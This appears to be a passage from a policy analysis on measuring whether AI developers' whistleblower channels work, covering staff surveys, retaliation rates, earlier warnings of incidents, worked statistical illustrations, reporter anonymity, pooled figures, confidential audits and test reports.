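The first three measures cover only reports that reach the channel. To find out how many people kept quiet, a survey has to ask staff whether they saw a serious problem in the past year and, if so, whom they told. Case studies of whistleblowers cannot provide this figure. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends that an AI whistleblower programme offer rewards, protection, anonymity and advice, and have enough staff and money. The advice is sensible, but the dataset includes only whistleblowers, not people in the same position who stayed silent.

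If formal channels warn of danger, people should report serious problems at least as readily as minor ones. A company could distort a survey that tests this by leaving out contractors and former staff, who may have the worst experiences, or by defining "problem" so narrowly that few people say they saw one. The survey should also separate reports to the channel from conversations with a manager, which may solve a problem before anyone needs the channel.

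Retaliation can be measured as the share of reporters who later lose their job, pay or responsibilities, minus the share among similar colleagues who made no report, since some reporters would have lost these anyway. If 12 percent of reporters and 7 percent of comparable colleagues left against their will within two years, the difference would be 5 percentage points. NAVEX's substantiation rate for retaliation complaints does not measure this, because it covers only people who complained to the same company. An employer could evade the measure by waiting until the two years are over, paying people to leave quietly, or using slights that don't appear in personnel records. Nowers and Terracol recommend asking people who complained of retaliation about their experience when the case closes and again after six months or a year, which would catch some of this.

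Retaliation rates distinguish a working channel from an empty one less reliably than the other measures do. Some of the whistleblowers VoiceGuard surveyed said their report had led to changes even though they had not felt protected. A channel with a high retaliation rate may work this year but is likely to receive fewer warnings in later years.

The last measure is the share of incidents discovered by outsiders that staff had already warned about through the channel. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, an auditor could have checked whether anyone had used OpenAI's hotline to warn that the test environment was weak. If nobody had, staff may have kept silent or may not have known. If somebody had, the channel received the warning but the company failed to act on it in time. A high score therefore means that staff report problems but the company doesn't follow up in time. Wells Fargo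 would have scored very high, since its staff had been reporting false accounts for years before the *Los Angeles Times* did.

This measure also leaves out a channel's best work, the incidents that reports prevented, so it should be read alongside the number of changed decisions. A company could manipulate it by counting a vague old complaint as an earlier warning. An auditor should therefore compare the report's text with the incident.

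A study of British councils shows why such comparisons are useful but difficult. Furney's *Whistleblowing reports ‘surge by up to 250 percent’ at councils* describes research that found almost no sexual harassment cases among councils' whistleblowing reports, despite a national rise in harassment at work. The article quotes the view that many employees may not feel safe raising it formally. Employees may also have used a separate personnel procedure, so an auditor would need to search every channel before concluding that nobody had spoken up.

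### Illustration 1: a year with no grave reports upheld

The numbers in this example and the next two are invented. Suppose investigators uphold an average of two grave reports a year at a developer with a working channel and 0.2 a year at a developer with an empty one. If the reports arrive independently, the probability of a year with none is e^−2, or 14 percent, for the working channel and e^−0.2, or 82 percent, for the empty one.

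A year with none is thus about six times as likely if the channel is empty as if it works. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of an empty channel at about 86 percent. A second such year would raise the odds from 6 to 1 to about 37 to 1.

This reasoning assumes that there were grave problems to report. In a year without any, neither channel would have grave cases to uphold, so a count of zero would be no evidence either way. Suppose there was an even chance that the year was free of grave problems, and that the averages of 2 and 0.2 apply only to the other years. The odds in favour of an empty channel are then 1.6 to 1, down from 6 to 1. A developer that reports no grave cases can always argue that it had no grave problems, so outsiders need other evidence to judge the claim.

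Positive results are more informative. Two upheld reports in a year favour a working channel over an empty one by more than 16 to 1. The possibility that the year was problem-free does not weaken this evidence, because such a year could not have produced upheld reports. The company might still have ignored the reports after upholding them, so the next check is whether its plans changed.

### Illustration 2: twenty test reports, all answered

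Suppose an outside body sends 20 test reports to a channel over a year and gets a proper answer to each. The channel may still fail to answer about 14 percent of reports properly. At that failure rate, the probability of 20 proper answers in a row is 0.86 to the 20th power, or about 5 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level the test rules out only higher failure rates.

To rule out a failure rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the tester would need 59 answers without a failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take 299. If the channel answered 19 of 20 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22 percent.

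Simple tests can still find serious faults. Case IQ mentions that Colorado's human services department changed the e-mail address of its child-abuse hotline but left the old address active, and missed more than 300 tips in four years. One test message to each advertised address would have revealed this. But test messages, however many are answered, would not show that investigators understood a complicated report or that managers acted on it.

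### Illustration 3: estimating the problems nobody reported

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A similar method can estimate how many problems a channel missed. Suppose staff reported 12 serious problems through the channel in a year, and an independent safety audit found 10, 4 of which were among the 12.

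The channel had received reports of 4 of the 10 problems the audit found, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all problems, its 12 reports cover 40 percent of the total, so there were about 30 problems. The general formula is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap: 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. Together the two sources found 18 different problems, which leaves about 12 that neither found.

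The method works only if a problem on one list is as likely as any other to be on the second. In practice, conspicuous problems are more likely to appear on both. Suppose there were 60 problems, 20 of them conspicuous and 40 well hidden. Staff report 10 of the conspicuous ones and 2 of the hidden ones, while the auditors find 8 and 2. By chance alone, about 4 conspicuous problems and no hidden ones would be on both lists. The totals are again 12, 10 and 4, so the formula still gives 30, half the true number. This is especially worrying because the most dangerous problems may be the ones that few people can see.

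Dependence can also push the estimate upwards. If auditors skip problems that staff have already reported, the overlap shrinks, and an overlap of 2 instead of 4 doubles the estimate to 60. If the auditors read the channel's files first and check everything in them, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. The auditors should therefore finish their own list before they see the channel's. Even then, numbers this small give only a rough idea, because one more or one fewer problem in the overlap changes the estimate from 30 to 24 or 40.

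### Few developers, identifiable reporters and trade secrets

Each of the few frontier developers might receive only two or three grave reports a year, so one unusual case could change its score greatly. A company that changed its plans after one of two grave reports would score 50 percent, but a different decision on either report would have made its score 100 percent or zero.

Publishing exact numbers could also reveal who reported. Suppose a developer announces that it received one report about biological weapons in the spring, when only three people were running tests in that area. Their managers would have a short list of suspects. Nowers and Terracol recommend replacing small numbers with ranges such as "1-3" and giving exact figures only above three or five.

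Ranges protect people but make the measures considerably less informative. The first illustration still works, because readers can tell "none" from "1-3". But if a company received "1-3" grave reports and changed its plans after "1-3" of them, the share could be anywhere from a third to all of them. Ranges can also fail to protect people when the company publishes overlapping totals. If the figure for all staff is 9 and the figure for all staff outside the safety team is 8, the safety team made one report.

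Trade secrets are another difficulty, because a convincing account of a changed decision may have to describe an unreleased model or a security flaw. California's yearly summary must leave trade secrets out. The concern is legitimate, but a company could also use it as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results. An outside body should decide which details are too sensitive to publish.

### Pooled figures, confidential audits and announced tests

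Developers could combine their figures so that no number identifies a person or company. A regulator could do this with Nowers and Terracol's indicators, adding questions about gravity and timing. At the rates in the first illustration, six working channels would together produce about 36 upheld grave reports in three years and six empty ones about 4, a difference large enough to tell the two cases apart easily.

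Pooling is a good way to learn whether the industry's channels work on average, but it would be much worse at finding a single bad channel. If five channels worked and one was empty, the expected total would be about 31 instead of 36. Chance alone could easily move a total of that size by 6 in either direction, so nobody could tell that one company's channel was empty. The total would therefore be little help to an engineer deciding whether to trust a particular channel. By the end of the three years, the figures would also partly describe models that developers had already replaced.

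A confidential audit avoids most of these problems. Because there are so few grave reports, auditors could read them all, interview the people involved and compare the company's plans before and after each report. They could then publish a judgment on each company without describing any report. For example, they could say whether the company had investigated every grave report independently and reached a decision on each before deployment.

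An audit's result would depend on the auditors' independence and the questions they asked. The OCC's examiners reviewed Wells Fargo's hotline and still missed the cause of the false accounts. Auditors of AI companies should therefore read the rejected reports as well as the accepted ones, and ask whether the company answered the question the insider raised. They would need technical experts to judge the answer, and they should be able to contact former staff without going through the company. A regulator should choose the auditors, because those who depend on the developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient.

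Sending test reports through a channel could check the parts of it that an audit of old files cannot, including whether messages arrive at all. Soltes's tests stopped at the first reply, partly because of the risk of liability. Much of that risk would go away if the company agreed in advance to receive tests during the year, without knowing when they would come or what they would contain. The tester could then answer follow-up questions and include a detail that only a careful reader would notice.

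Developers would struggle to handle enough tests to produce precise results. Sixty tests spread evenly over six companies could show that the average failure rate was below about 5 percent, but the 10 at each company would rule out only rates above 26 percent. Ten tests a year that simulate grave reports would also far outnumber the two real ones expected at a working channel. Staff might start assuming that any alarming message was a test, which would make the channel more dangerous than before. Most of the tests could simulate reports of ordinary misconduct instead, but those would reveal less about how the company handles grave warnings.

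A few test messages each year that report a grave danger would be a reasonable compromise. The company should have to treat every message as real until the tester reveals otherwise, and the tester should do so before engineers spend weeks on an invented danger. The tester should also intervene if the company starts looking for the author, because it might wrongly identify a real employee. An attempt to unmask an anonymous reporter would be an important result that the company's own statistics would be unlikely to show.

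Confidential audits deserve priority because only they can establish whether a particular company changed a decision in time. Sending a few test reports would cost little and could begin under a voluntary agreement. Staff surveys are also needed, because audits and test reports cannot count the employees who saw a danger and told no one.
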